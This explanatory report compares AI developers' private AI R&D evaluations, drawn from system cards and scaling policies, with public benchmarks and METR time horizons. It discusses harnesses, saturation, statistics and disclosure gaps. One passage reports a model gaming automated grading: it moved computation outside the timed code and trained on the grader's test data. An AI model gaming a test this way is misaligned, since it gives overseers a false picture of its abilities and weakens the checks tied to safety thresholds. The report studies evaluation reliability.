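# Checking AI developers' internal AI R&amp;D results against public benchmarks

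## What developers report and what outsiders can check

AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, test how well their models can do the companies' own work, such as fixing research code or answering job interview questions. They keep these tests private but publish summary figures. Outsiders cannot rerun the tests, so they compare the figures with public benchmarks, which have published designs and can be run by outsiders at least in part. The comparison matters because developers have promised to take extra precautions once AI speeds up AI development beyond a certain point.

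OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), published when the company released the two models, shows the difficulty. A system card is a document in which a developer reports its tests of a model. This one gives pass rates of 44% for o3 and 39% for o4-mini on a test built from OpenAI's own pull requests, which are changes that programmers propose to a shared body of code. For each task, OpenAI restored one of its code repositories to its state before an employee's change, gave the model a written description of what to change, and let it edit the files with command-line tools and Python. An attempt counted as a success only if it passed all of the task's hidden unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code behaves as it should.

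Outsiders can do little to check the 44% figure or compare it with other models' results. They cannot see whether the pull requests were small repairs or serious changes to training code, and they cannot give the same tasks to another company's model. OpenAI did not even let its models browse the web during the test, because it feared its code would leak onto the internet.

### The vocabulary of testing

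AI R&D is the research and engineering used to build and improve AI systems. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide it into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. They include writing and debugging code in designing experiments. They point out that current benchmarks mostly test software engineering and largely leave out choosing what to study. They also doubt that scores translate directly into productivity, because a tool that does well on isolated tasks may fit badly into a real workplace.

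An internal suite is a set of test tasks, such as the pull-request test, that a developer keeps private and runs on its own models. OpenAI built another from its interview questions for research engineers, with 97 multiple-choice questions and 18 coding problems. Both o3 and o4-mini scored close to perfect on the coding problems, and OpenAI concluded that this test was saturated, meaning that models now score too high for it to distinguish between them. OpenAI added that an interview problem takes about an hour, while real research takes from a month to more than a year, so a perfect score is weak evidence of how a model would do on longer work.

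A harness is the software that supplies a model's tools, prompts and budget during a test. It can change a score substantially, even on a public benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests whether a model can resolve real software issues from GitHub. OpenAI ran its older models on it in the Agentless harness, with five tries at each task. From o3-mini onward, it used its own harness and averaged over four tries. It also ran a fixed set of 477 tasks that it had validated on its own infrastructure. Some of the improvement from the older models to o3 may therefore come from the harness, and an outsider with only the two scores cannot tell how much.

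Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. OpenAI suspected that o3-mini did poorly on the pull requests because it followed instructions badly and had trouble with the format for calling tools. Problems like these can lower a score even when a model is able to write the code, so OpenAI described its results as probable lower bounds on what the models could do.

Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. Public benchmarks are exposed to it because their tasks often come from public code and published papers. Information can also leak during the test itself. In PaperBench, a model must reproduce 20 published machine-learning papers from scratch, and OpenAI reported only runs without browsing because information about the papers is online. Private tasks are safer, but perhaps not entirely safe, because a developer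 could train a model on its own code and outsiders would have no way of finding out.

### The thresholds at stake

Both companies have policies that attach consequences to the automation of AI R&D. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, 2026, sets a threshold that Anthropic can reach in either of two ways. The first is that its models become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to advance at double the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. The earlier rate means both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest it has seen, over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI.

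"Double" here means two years' worth of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, a developer in a normal year uses 3 times as much computing power and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient, so the effective scale of training becomes 9 times as large. Two such years multiply it by 81, so doubled progress means growth of about 81 times in one year, whereas doubling the normal year's multiplier would give only 18. Doubling progress also differs from doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the input need not bring twice the progress. An earlier version of the policy described compressing two years of progress into one, and Anthropic clarified the wording after readers noted that it could refer either to capabilities or to researchers' productivity.

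If the threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, full logging and analysis of its critical AI development work, systematic alignment assessments, and risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. These plans are only weakly binding. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version of the policy by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the commitment at this threshold as one to pursue goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic says these are public goals, not hard commitments.

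OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists AI self-improvement as one of three tracked categories of risk, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities. A model rates High in this category if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. This rating triggers security controls, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary. Under the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI may not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a Critical model, the level above, it must also do so during development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was in preparation, so these rules may have changed.

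In July 2026, none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached a High rating for self-improvement, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Four months later GPT-6.2 Astra did, while GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, did not. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the finding and credits OpenAI for admitting it "rather than dodging".

That remark points to a conflict of interest. A developer that sells models has reason to make them look strong to customers and investors. It also has reason to find that a model falls just short of a threshold, because crossing it brings costs and possibly attention from regulators. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) make the point about regulators in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, where they discuss disclosures about highly autonomous models. An outsider therefore cannot assume that errors in published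 figures all lean one way. The bias may even differ between the performance and risk pages of a single system card.

Developers' reports also include judgments. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the model's gains were above the earlier trend. It attributed the gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research and concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that the model did not cross the threshold. Outsiders may be able to test whether the gains were above trend, but Anthropic's explanation for them is much harder to test from public data.

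### Four levels of access

Outsiders may have access to published summary figures, a released model, a model before its release, or the developer's internal data. Most people have only the figures. They can check whether these are consistent from one system card to the next, but scores from different cards may not be directly comparable. In the o3 system card, OpenAI repeated two older models' pull-request scores from previous cards, for reference only. It had since corrected the grading of a minority of the tasks, and it estimated that the correction might raise older models' scores by 1 to 5 percentage points.

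Once a developer releases a model, anyone who can pay for it can run public benchmarks on it, but the released model is not always the one in the system card. OpenAI's best result on SWE-bench Verified, 71%, came from a "helpful-only" version of o3, which lacks the usual safeguards and is not available to ordinary customers. Models also change after release. OpenAI cautions that its comparison figures for live models come from the latest versions and may differ slightly from those it published at launch.

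Some outside testers get early access to models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, spent 15 days testing o3 and o4-mini before their release and also received some of OpenAI's internal test results. METR tested earlier checkpoints, which are versions saved before the models were final, so its results and OpenAI's may not match exactly. Anthropic likewise gave Claude Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations.

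Inspecting internal data is the most thorough kind of check and the least common. Anthropic has shared existing internal documents with METR and answered METR's questions about the risks from Anthropic's models. Charnock and colleagues would like to see this arrangement expanded. They say developers hold back information because the share of computing power that goes to internal work could reveal their research strategy, and because news of a large shift towards internal use could push competitors to speed up. Like Chan and colleagues, they propose that developers share the more sensitive information confidentially with auditors or governments.

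The law so far requires fairly little detail from developers. California's SB 53 requires them to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on them to report how they have used a model to develop others. According to Charnock and colleagues, neither specifies what information about internal deployments developers should disclose.

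### The delay between internal use and release

A developer's staff normally work with a model before the public can. Anthropic opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to internal use on February 24, 2026 and published the system card six weeks later, on April 7. Even then, it gave access only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a period of restricted internal use before Astra models became more widely available inside the company and were then released. At the US government's request, OpenAI began the release of GPT-5.6 with a small group of trusted partners.

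Public trends therefore lag behind internal ones. If scores on an index rise by *r* points a year and every model reaches the public *L* years after staff begin to use it, the best public model trails the best internal model by *r* × *L* points. At 12 points a year, a six-week delay produces a gap of about 1.4 points, and a six-month delay produces a gap of 6 points.

While the pace and the delay stay constant, both lines have the same slope, so an outsider can still compare rates of progress accurately. If internal progress doubles to 2*r*, the public line keeps its old slope for another *L* years while the gap between the two grows to 2*r* × *L*. During that interval, a developer could truthfully report an acceleration that no public benchmark shows. The delay can also change. If a developer holds back a strong model, its public progress will look slower than its internal progress, even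 if its research continues at the same speed.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra shows why this matters for the thresholds. OpenAI called it the first model rated High in self-improvement that it was deploying *externally*, which leaves open whether an internal model had reached that level before. As a partial remedy, Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report their internal models' scores on a few public benchmarks at every major update, or every 90 days if that comes sooner.

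### Three kinds of comparison

An outsider can check a developer's figure by running the same test again, looking at how the same model does on different tests, or comparing how fast two measures are rising. People easily confuse these checks, but a disagreement means something different in each.

The narrowest check is to repeat the developer's test. If an outsider runs SWE-bench Verified on a released model and gets a lower score than the developer did, the difference must come from the harness, the number of tries, the choice of tasks, the model version, or chance. A matching score would show that the developer's result is reproducible, but not that the benchmark measures anything important about research. Outsiders cannot repeat a private test suite unless the developer gives them access.

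Two tests can rank the same models differently even when neither contains an error. On OpenAI's pull requests, o3 scored 44% and o4-mini 39%, but on PaperBench, o4-mini scored 24% and o3 18%. The first test involves changing an existing codebase, while the second involves rebuilding a paper's experiments from scratch. OpenAI ran both tests and reported the results in the same system card, so the reversal is not a sign that it inflated either one. Before treating such a disagreement as evidence against a developer, an outsider would need to know how closely scores on the two tests usually correlate.

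Comparing rates comes closest to Anthropic's threshold, which concerns the speed of progress. Constant differences cancel out in this comparison. If a developer's private harness adds five points to every model's score, the scores are too high but the yearly gain is right. But if the harness improves from one model to the next, that improvement looks like progress in the models. Saturation makes progress look slower, because the successor to a model that solves 95% of a test can score at most five points higher, however much better it is. An internal suite that still has hard tasks could therefore show rapid progress while an older public benchmark shows almost none.

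## Internal test suites built from developers' own work

OpenAI builds many of its private tests from work its staff have already finished, so someone at the company knows the right answer and roughly how much effort it took to find. Anthropic instead sets its models engineering problems with measurable results, such as making a program run faster, and compares the results with what a person could achieve in a given number of hours.

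### From a pull request to a test task

Suppose an OpenAI engineer corrected a function that loaded training data in the wrong order. In the pull-request test, the model would get the uncorrected code and a written description of the change. It would then have to pass hidden tests, which might check that the data now arrive in the right order and that the rest of the loader still works. OpenAI says that people wrote the descriptions, the tests and some hints, but it does not explain what the hints contain or when a model receives them.

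Writing new descriptions should make the tasks fairer. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers on public projects write issues and pull requests for each other, often during long discussions, so the description, the final code and the tests may not match. The tests can also be too strict, because a programmer wrote them to check one particular change. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* lists similar faults in the original SWE-bench, including vague task statements and tests that fail because of the operating system or the version of Python. These faults make a model look weaker than it is. Writing tasks by hand does not prevent all of them, since OpenAI had to correct the grading of some of its own pull-request tasks.

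OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) still used the pull-request test. By March 2026, in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI had replaced it with Monorepo-Bench, which uses the same procedure but takes all its tasks from one large internal repository. OpenAI does not say whether any of the old tasks carried over, so outsiders cannot combine the two sets of scores into one trend. In July 2026, OpenAI dropped Monorepo-Bench too, because it was becoming saturated.

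It is also unclear which harness OpenAI used. In both 2025 documents, OpenAI says ChatGPT agent, a separate system, edits the files, although the addendum is about GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI may have run the new model in ChatGPT agent's harness, or it may have reused an old sentence. It does sometimes reuse text. The self-improvement section of its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 opens by ruling out High capability for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the previous model. Test settings can also differ from the public ones. OpenAI ran GPT-5's risk tests at a higher verbosity than paying developers could select, and it warns that verbosity can change scores.

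### Interview questions and research bottlenecks

The coding problems in OpenAI's interview test are self-contained, and OpenAI treats their unit tests as part of the information given to the model. A model that sees the tests can check its answer before submitting it, which it can't do in the pull-request test. OpenAI's models had scored about equally on the multiple-choice questions since o1, and the coding problems were already saturated by April 2025. The GPT-5 card from August 2025 no longer includes the interview test among its self-improvement tests.

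That card does include a much harder test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, built from 20 research or engineering problems that each delayed a major project at OpenAI by at least a day. Some also affected the outcome of large training runs. Typical problems are an unexpected loss of performance, a strange training metric or a subtle bug. The model has to diagnose each problem and explain its cause, working in a container (an isolated computing environment) with the relevant code and the files from the original run.

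OpenAI reports the results as pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. It does not say whether people or another model judge the explanations, how complete an explanation must be, or how many attempts the scores are based on. One attempt at each of the 20 problems can only give a multiple of 5%, but the best score OpenAI reported in March 2026 was 8.33%. Three attempts per problem, with five successes in 60 attempts, would produce that figure.

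In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew this test too, after a review found that some of the problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions. Four months earlier, OpenAI had cited its self-improvement tests, including this one, as grounds for ruling out High capability in GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI did not say how many problems were impossible, so nobody outside the company knows how far the models were from the highest possible score. If five of the 20 problems were impossible, the highest possible score would be 75%, which would not explain a score below 10%.

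### OpenAI's replacements in 2026

OpenAI's main new test of this kind is the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, which it had already used for GPT-5.5. The test uses 41 real bugs from research experiments that each took experienced researchers hours to days to resolve. OpenAI expects debugging to be an early sign of research ability because it requires searching through a lot of information but no new infrastructure. The evaluation also includes six tasks in which a model must rediscover either misbehaviour by a model or a faulty training environment, without being told what to look for.

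The pass mark depends on which result OpenAI is reporting. When it plotted success against task length, it counted any help that would unblock the researcher as a pass, even a partial explanation of the cause. It also called its estimates of human working time "very rough". GPT-5.5's main score was a median of 50.5%, which is not a whole number of bugs out of 41, so the scoring must involve partial credit or averaging. GPT-6 Astra's later score of 78.05% corresponds to 32 out of 41. OpenAI says this is below its "indicative threshold" for High capability but does not give the threshold in the text.

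In KernelGen 1P, another of the new tests, the model has to write kernels for OpenAI's own hardware. A kernel is a small program that performs a basic operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a chip. The kernel must be correct and run faster than a baseline, and the model must not cheat by doing the work on another processor or manipulating the timing measurement. Outsiders could not fully repeat this test even if OpenAI published the tasks, because they do not have the hardware.

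OpenAI discloses much more about NanoGPT, in which the model speeds up the training of a small language model on one graphics processor. The score is

(baseline time − new time) / baseline time,

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Halving the training time therefore scores 0.5. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means that it cuts the time to about 28% of the baseline and trains the model roughly 3.6 times as fast. The formula also compresses large gains: a tenfold speedup scores 0.90 and a twentyfold speedup only 0.95. OpenAI completes the suite with adapted versions of two public benchmarks, PostTrainBench and MLE-Bench.

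### Anthropic's thresholds in human hours

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports five engineering tasks and a collection called "internal suite 2". For the five tasks, it converts results into hours of human work. In the kernel task, a fourfold speedup counts as one hour, a 200-fold speedup as eight and a 300-fold speedup as 40. The scale is very uneven, since going from fourfold to 200-fold adds seven hours and going from 200-fold to 300-fold adds 32.

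The other four tasks each have one threshold:

- In time-series forecasting, the model predicts future values in a sequence of data. Its score is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between its predictions and the true values. An error below 5.3 on the hard version counts as 40 hours.
- In language-model training, the model makes a training program run faster. An average speedup of more than 4× counts as four to eight hours.
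- In the quadruped task, the model uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to control a four-legged robot. A score above 12 counts as four hours.
- In the compiler task, the model writes a compiler, a program that translates code into a form that a computer can run. Passing 90% of the complex tests counts as 40 hours.

Internal suite 2 has a threshold of 0.6 but no equivalent in hours, and the card does not describe the suite's contents. Anthropic refers readers to its earlier Claude Opus 4.6 card for detailed descriptions of the tasks.

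Anthropic designed the suite to rule out dangerous capability. A model that failed these tasks probably lacked skills it would need to speed up AI research, but passing them did not show that a model could do so. Mythos Preview and the models just before it did so well that the suite can no longer rule anything out, and Anthropic did not use the results to decide whether Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold. The card is not entirely consistent about how well the model did. Anthropic writes that it exceeds "top human performance thresholds" on all the tasks, but it passed only 77.2% of the compiler tests, short of the 90% that counts as 40 hours.

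The harness also made a large difference on the kernel task. With Anthropic's standard harness, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a speedup of 190×, just below the eight-hour threshold. With an experimental harness it reached 427×, well above the 40-hour threshold and above the 399× that the newer Mythos Preview achieved with the standard harness. Anthropic also found that a bug had limited some models to 200,000 tokens of context, although they could handle a million, so it reran the Opus 4.6 tests.

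Automatic grading also gives models a chance to cheat. In the language-model training task, Mythos Preview moved the computation into a function outside the timed part, which then only had to look up the answer. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting model on it. Anthropic excluded the attempts its checks flagged, and people reviewed every attempt that set a maximum score. An outsider who sees only the final numbers has to trust that these checks caught all the cheating.

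### What the companies disclose

The table compares what the companies say about their private tests. It covers the text of OpenAI's system cards and, for Anthropic, only the Mythos Preview card.

| Test | Number of tasks | Human comparison | Harness | Attempts and margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: pull requests, later Monorepo-Bench | Not stated | Employees made the original changes; times not stated | Command-line tools and Python | Not stated |
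| OpenAI: interview questions | 97 multiple-choice, 18 coding | About one hour per task; no human scores | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI: OpenAI-Proof Q&A | 20 | More than a day for a team | Container with code and run files | Pass@1; number of attempts and margin not stated |
| OpenAI: research debugging | 41 bugs, plus 6 auditing tasks | Hours to days per bug | Not stated | Median for GPT-5.5; number of attempts and margin not stated |
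| OpenAI: KernelGen 1P | Not stated | Not stated | Kernel-development environment with tests | Not stated |
| Anthropic: kernel | One hard task | 4× = 1 hour; 200× = 8 hours; 300× = 40 hours | "Standard" or "experimental", not described | Best result; number of attempts not stated |
| Anthropic: forecasting | One hard version | Error below 5.3 = 40 hours | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic: language-model training | Not stated | Above 4× = 4–8 hours | Not stated | Average; number of attempts not stated |
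| Anthropic: quadruped | Not stated | Above 12 = 4 hours | Not stated | Highest score; number of attempts not stated |
| Anthropic: compiler | Number of tests not stated | 90% = 40 hours | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic: internal suite 2 | Not stated | Threshold of 0.6, with no hours | Not stated | Not stated |

The fewer tasks a test has, the more of a difference in scores could be luck. If a model has probability *p* of solving each of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). On the pull-request test, o3 scored 44% and o4-mini scored 39%. With 100 tasks, and treating the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, so the 5-point lead could easily be chance. With 1,000 tasks it would be about 2.2 points, and the lead would probably be real. OpenAI has not published *n*, so outsiders cannot judge whether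 the lead is likely to be real. The debugging test has 41 bugs, so by the same formula, GPT-6 Astra's score of 78% has a 95% margin of error of roughly 13 points either way.

Anthropic reports the best speedup for the kernel task and the highest score for the quadruped task. A model's best result is likely to be better when it gets more attempts, even if its ability stays the same. If Anthropic gave one model 10 attempts and the next model 50, the second would have an advantage that readers could not see from the card.

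### Why realistic tasks can still mislead

Private tasks have several advantages. One of OpenAI's main goals in this area is to measure when models can automate the job of an OpenAI research engineer, and past pull requests are samples of that job. Outside test designers would struggle to recreate a failed training run with all its code and logs, or to find out how long it delayed a project. Contamination is also less likely because the tasks are unpublished.

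The protection is weakest for the interview questions. Technical interviews cover standard topics, and textbooks and practice websites are full of similar problems. A model could score well because it was trained on those problems, even if OpenAI's exact wording never leaked. Because the questions are multiple-choice, a model can also get some right by guessing.

Results on internal pull requests are hard to compare with public benchmarks because a company's repositories differ from public code. They contain in-house tools and conventions that may be missing from a model's training data, so a model that does well on public projects could do worse on internal code. But a model trained on its developer's code would have an advantage there that it would not have in other repositories. Either effect could create a gap between internal and public scores, and an outsider cannot tell which effect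 is responsible.

OpenAI-Proof Q&A can include only bottlenecks that someone has already solved, so it leaves out problems that nobody solved or noticed. The pull-request test provides a description of the required change, so it doesn't measure the ability to decide what is worth changing, which engineers often have to do.

### Passing tests and mergeable code

Unit tests check whether code works, but the programmers who maintain a codebase also care whether it is readable, documented and properly tested. They decide whether to merge a pull request (accept it into the main version of the code). In August 2025, METR published a small study of how often AI-written code would meet their standard.

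METR gave 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Human maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. METR graded the agent's code with tests that the original programmers had written. The agent did not see the tests, so the design closely resembles OpenAI's pull-request test. The agent passed 38% of the time, with a 95% margin of error of 19 points. METR excluded several runs in which the agent found the human solution on GitHub. Using a private repository with browsing switched off largely removes that risk.

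The researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand, and none was ready to merge. Only four had passed the human-written tests. METR estimated that fixing those four would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the average time the maintainers had taken to do the original work. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. In one, the core function was wrong even though the code had passed every test.

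The sample of four pull requests is very small. METR called its repair times rough, subjective estimates, and the people who made these estimates were not the original programmers. Both projects also have unusually high standards, and METR used a basic harness without much elicitation.

A larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), had a similar result. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three well-known projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. METR found that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the contributions that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in their decisions. METR does not treat this as a fundamental limit on the agents' ability, because the agents could not revise their code after feedback,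 as a human programmer would. The agents were also from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the models of late 2026 may write cleaner code.

OpenAI's pull-request scores probably overstate how much of the models' work its engineers would accept, but nobody outside the company can say by how much. If the reviewers' rejection rate applied to o3, its score would fall from 44% to about 22%. The gap would be smaller if internal research code has looser standards than a mature public project, which it may. OpenAI could measure the gap by asking its engineers to review a sample of the model's successful changes without telling them who wrote the code.

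## The public benchmarks used for comparison

Four public benchmarks resemble parts of the companies' private tests. RE-Bench covers machine learning research engineering, MLE-bench covers building predictive models, PaperBench covers reproducing published research, and SWE-Lancer covers commercial software work. METR also publishes the time horizon, which combines results on many tasks into a single figure, expressed in human working time.

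METR made RE-Bench, and OpenAI made the other three benchmarks. They are public in that outsiders can inspect them and run at least part of them, but this does not make them independent of developers. OpenAI chose the tasks and the scoring rules, and *MLE-bench* (2024) suggests using the benchmark to measure model autonomy under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Still, OpenAI does not seem to have biased the tests towards its own models. When it introduced PaperBench and SWE-Lancer in early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on both.

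### RE-Bench

METR wanted a test in which people and AI agents (models together with the harnesses that let them act) would do the same work under the same conditions. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which consists of seven small research problems called environments. In one, the participant has to write a faster kernel. In another, the participant runs experiments on small models to predict the best settings for a larger one. In a third, the participant repairs a language model with scrambled embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model.

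Each participant, human or AI, gets a working but weak starting solution, a machine with one to six H100 graphics processors, and a way to score progress along the way. METR then rescales the results so that it can average them across environments:

normalised score = (result − starting score) / (reference score − starting score).

The reference score comes from a strong solution that METR prepared in advance. If the starting solution scores 20 and the reference solution scores 60, a raw score of 50 is normalized to 0.75. A participant who beats the reference scores above 1.

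The human baseline comes from 61 experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts. They scored above zero in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat the reference in 24% (about 17).

Given two hours per environment, the best AI agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the human experts. Given eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and given 32 hours, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

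Speed explains part of this. Wijk and colleagues found that agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, which helps most when time is short. Most of these solutions scored close to zero, but a few were very good, so agents can gain a lot from making many short attempts and keeping the best one. If each half-hour attempt had a 5% chance of producing a very good solution, 16 attempts would have a 1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56% chance of producing at least one. A person who works for eight hours can build on what they learned in the first few hours. The 32-hour figure for humans also combines separate attempts and counts the best expert's result. A claim that a model outperforms experts on such tasks is therefore incomplete unless it states how much time and how many attempts each side had.

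Poor results on the benchmark are more informative than good ones. Wijk and colleagues argue that agents that do much worse than experts with the same resources probably cannot automate the experts' work. Agents that do better might still be unable to, because the environments are smaller than real research projects and have clearer goals and quicker feedback. The test could also underrate agents, because they cost far less to run than experts cost to employ and would get many more attempts in a comparison at equal cost.

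Those results came from o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old models. METR has since added RE-Bench to the larger set of tasks it uses to estimate models' time horizons, and it also has newer tests of AI R&D. In September, METR (2026) reported testing Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks before the model's release. One of them, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, is a constrained version of a public contest and is similar to the NanoGPT test in OpenAI's private suite.

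### MLE-bench

Kaggle is a website where organisations post data and a prediction problem, and people compete to build the best model. MLE-bench consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions, with original prizes worth about $1.9 million in total. An agent gets the description and the data, and must clean the data, train a model and submit a file of predictions. Each competition has its own measure of accuracy, so to make results comparable, OpenAI checks where the agent's result would have placed on the human leaderboard and whether it would have earned a bronze, silver or gold medal.

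According to *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), a low-complexity task would take a person less than two hours, a medium-complexity task two to ten hours and a high-complexity task more than ten. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports 22 low-, 38 medium- and 15 high-complexity tasks.

The human baseline is large but less controlled than METR's. Kaggle competitors often work on a problem for weeks. Some of the leaderboards are years old, so an agent with modern software libraries may win a medal against people who had weaker tools. Past competitors often publish their methods, so a model may have seen good solutions during training. OpenAI included checks for contamination and plagiarism, but these cannot remove everything a model has learned about a famous competition.

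At the benchmark's launch in October 2024, the best agent won a medal in 16.9% of the competitions, or about 13 of the 75. It combined o1-preview with AIDE, a harness designed for Kaggle problems. Agents did well when a familiar method was enough but had trouble debugging and recovering from mistakes. A year later, *The FM Agent* reported a run on all 75 tasks in which a new agent beat every system it was compared with on every measure and almost always submitted a valid file. That gain reflects the model and harness together, so it does not show how much the underlying models had improved.

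Many groups run only part of the benchmark. *Agent Laboratory* (2025) used ten low-complexity competitions with text or tables, and gave its agent knowledge from Kaggle notebooks. The agent beat the median human in six competitions, and AIDE did so in five. A lead of one competition out of ten could easily be luck.

MLE-bench tests the middle of the research process, from preparing data to choosing, training and tuning a model. Each task supplies the problem and the measure of success. OpenAI's 2026 self-improvement suite still includes an adapted version of MLE-bench, so outsiders should not compare its scores directly with results from the original 75 competitions.

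### PaperBench

OpenAI released PaperBench in April 2025. In this benchmark, a model must reproduce the results of 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference without using the original authors' code. This covers reading research, implementing a method and running experiments, but not coming up with the idea.

OpenAI and the papers' authors wrote a marking scheme for each paper, with 8,316 requirements in total. The requirements cover whether the code implements a method correctly, whether it runs, and whether the results match the paper. A language model marks each requirement, and the score is a weighted average of the marks. o4-mini's 24% is therefore the share of the available credit it earned, not the share of papers it reproduced.

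For a human baseline, OpenAI recruited people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41% after 48 hours of work, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1. The best agent at launch scored 21% on the full set of papers. The AI scores are all from early models, and the human score comes from too few papers to be a precise target.

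OpenAI's 2026 suite does not include PaperBench. *PAPERBENCHX* (October 2026), by other researchers, extends PaperBench's test of whether AI can reproduce research into other scientific disciplines. This makes it a broader test of science but a less direct test of AI R&D.

### SWE-Lancer

SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI released in February 2025, uses 1,488 freelance jobs from the website Upwork, for which clients had paid $1 million in total. The jobs range from $50 bug fixes to features worth thousands of dollars. In one type of task, the model writes the code, and automated tests operate the finished application as a user would. In the other, the model acts as a manager choosing between freelancers' proposals, and it passes if it picks the one the real manager chose.

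OpenAI's human comparison is the known price for which a freelancer completed each job. It did not time people on these jobs. OpenAI reports how much money a model would have earned, which can give a different impression from the share of jobs completed. For example, a model that completes one $1,000 job and fails ten $50 jobs earns 67% of the money but completes only 9% of the jobs.

SWE-Lancer has the weakest connection to AI R&D of the four benchmarks. Its jobs involve ordinary commercial software, with no model training or experiments. Research engineers need many of the same skills, and the manager tasks test a little of the judgment needed to choose between technical plans. But the manager's choice is one person's opinion, and another proposal might have worked just as well. OpenAI's 2026 suite includes neither SWE-Lancer nor PaperBench.

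### What outsiders can run

The table includes METR's time-horizon suite for comparison.

| Benchmark | Maker | Human comparison | What outsiders can run | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | METR | 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts | All seven environments, with suitable hardware | Part of METR's time-horizon suite |
| MLE-bench | OpenAI | Kaggle leaderboards | All 75 competitions; some groups run subsets | Adapted version in OpenAI's suite |
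| PaperBench | OpenAI | PhD-level researchers on a few papers | All 20 papers | Absent from OpenAI's suite |
| SWE-Lancer | OpenAI | Prices of completed freelance jobs | A public portion worth about half of the $1 million | Absent from OpenAI's suite |
| Time-horizon suite | METR | Measured or estimated working times | Data and analysis code; some tasks are private | METR's main public measure |

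Outsiders may be unable to check a published score even when the benchmark's tasks are public. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 AI systems for automating research. Of these systems, 83% had public code, but only 38% had public random seeds or run records, which others would need to reproduce a result. An outsider who compares a company's private score with a public one may therefore be comparing two figures that nobody has independently reproduced.

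### Time horizon

The time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length, in human working time, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR first establishes how long each task takes a person. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average on which a few very slow attempts have less influence. For others it relies on estimates. It then runs the model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

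*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *H* is the 50% horizon and *b* determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is one half. If *b* were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of three hours.

The figure measures how difficult the tasks are, though people often misread it as the time a model can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The figure is also only an average. GPT-5 has a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

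An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can do a professional's daily work. METR's testers start with no knowledge of the project, so they take longer than an experienced employee would. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring.

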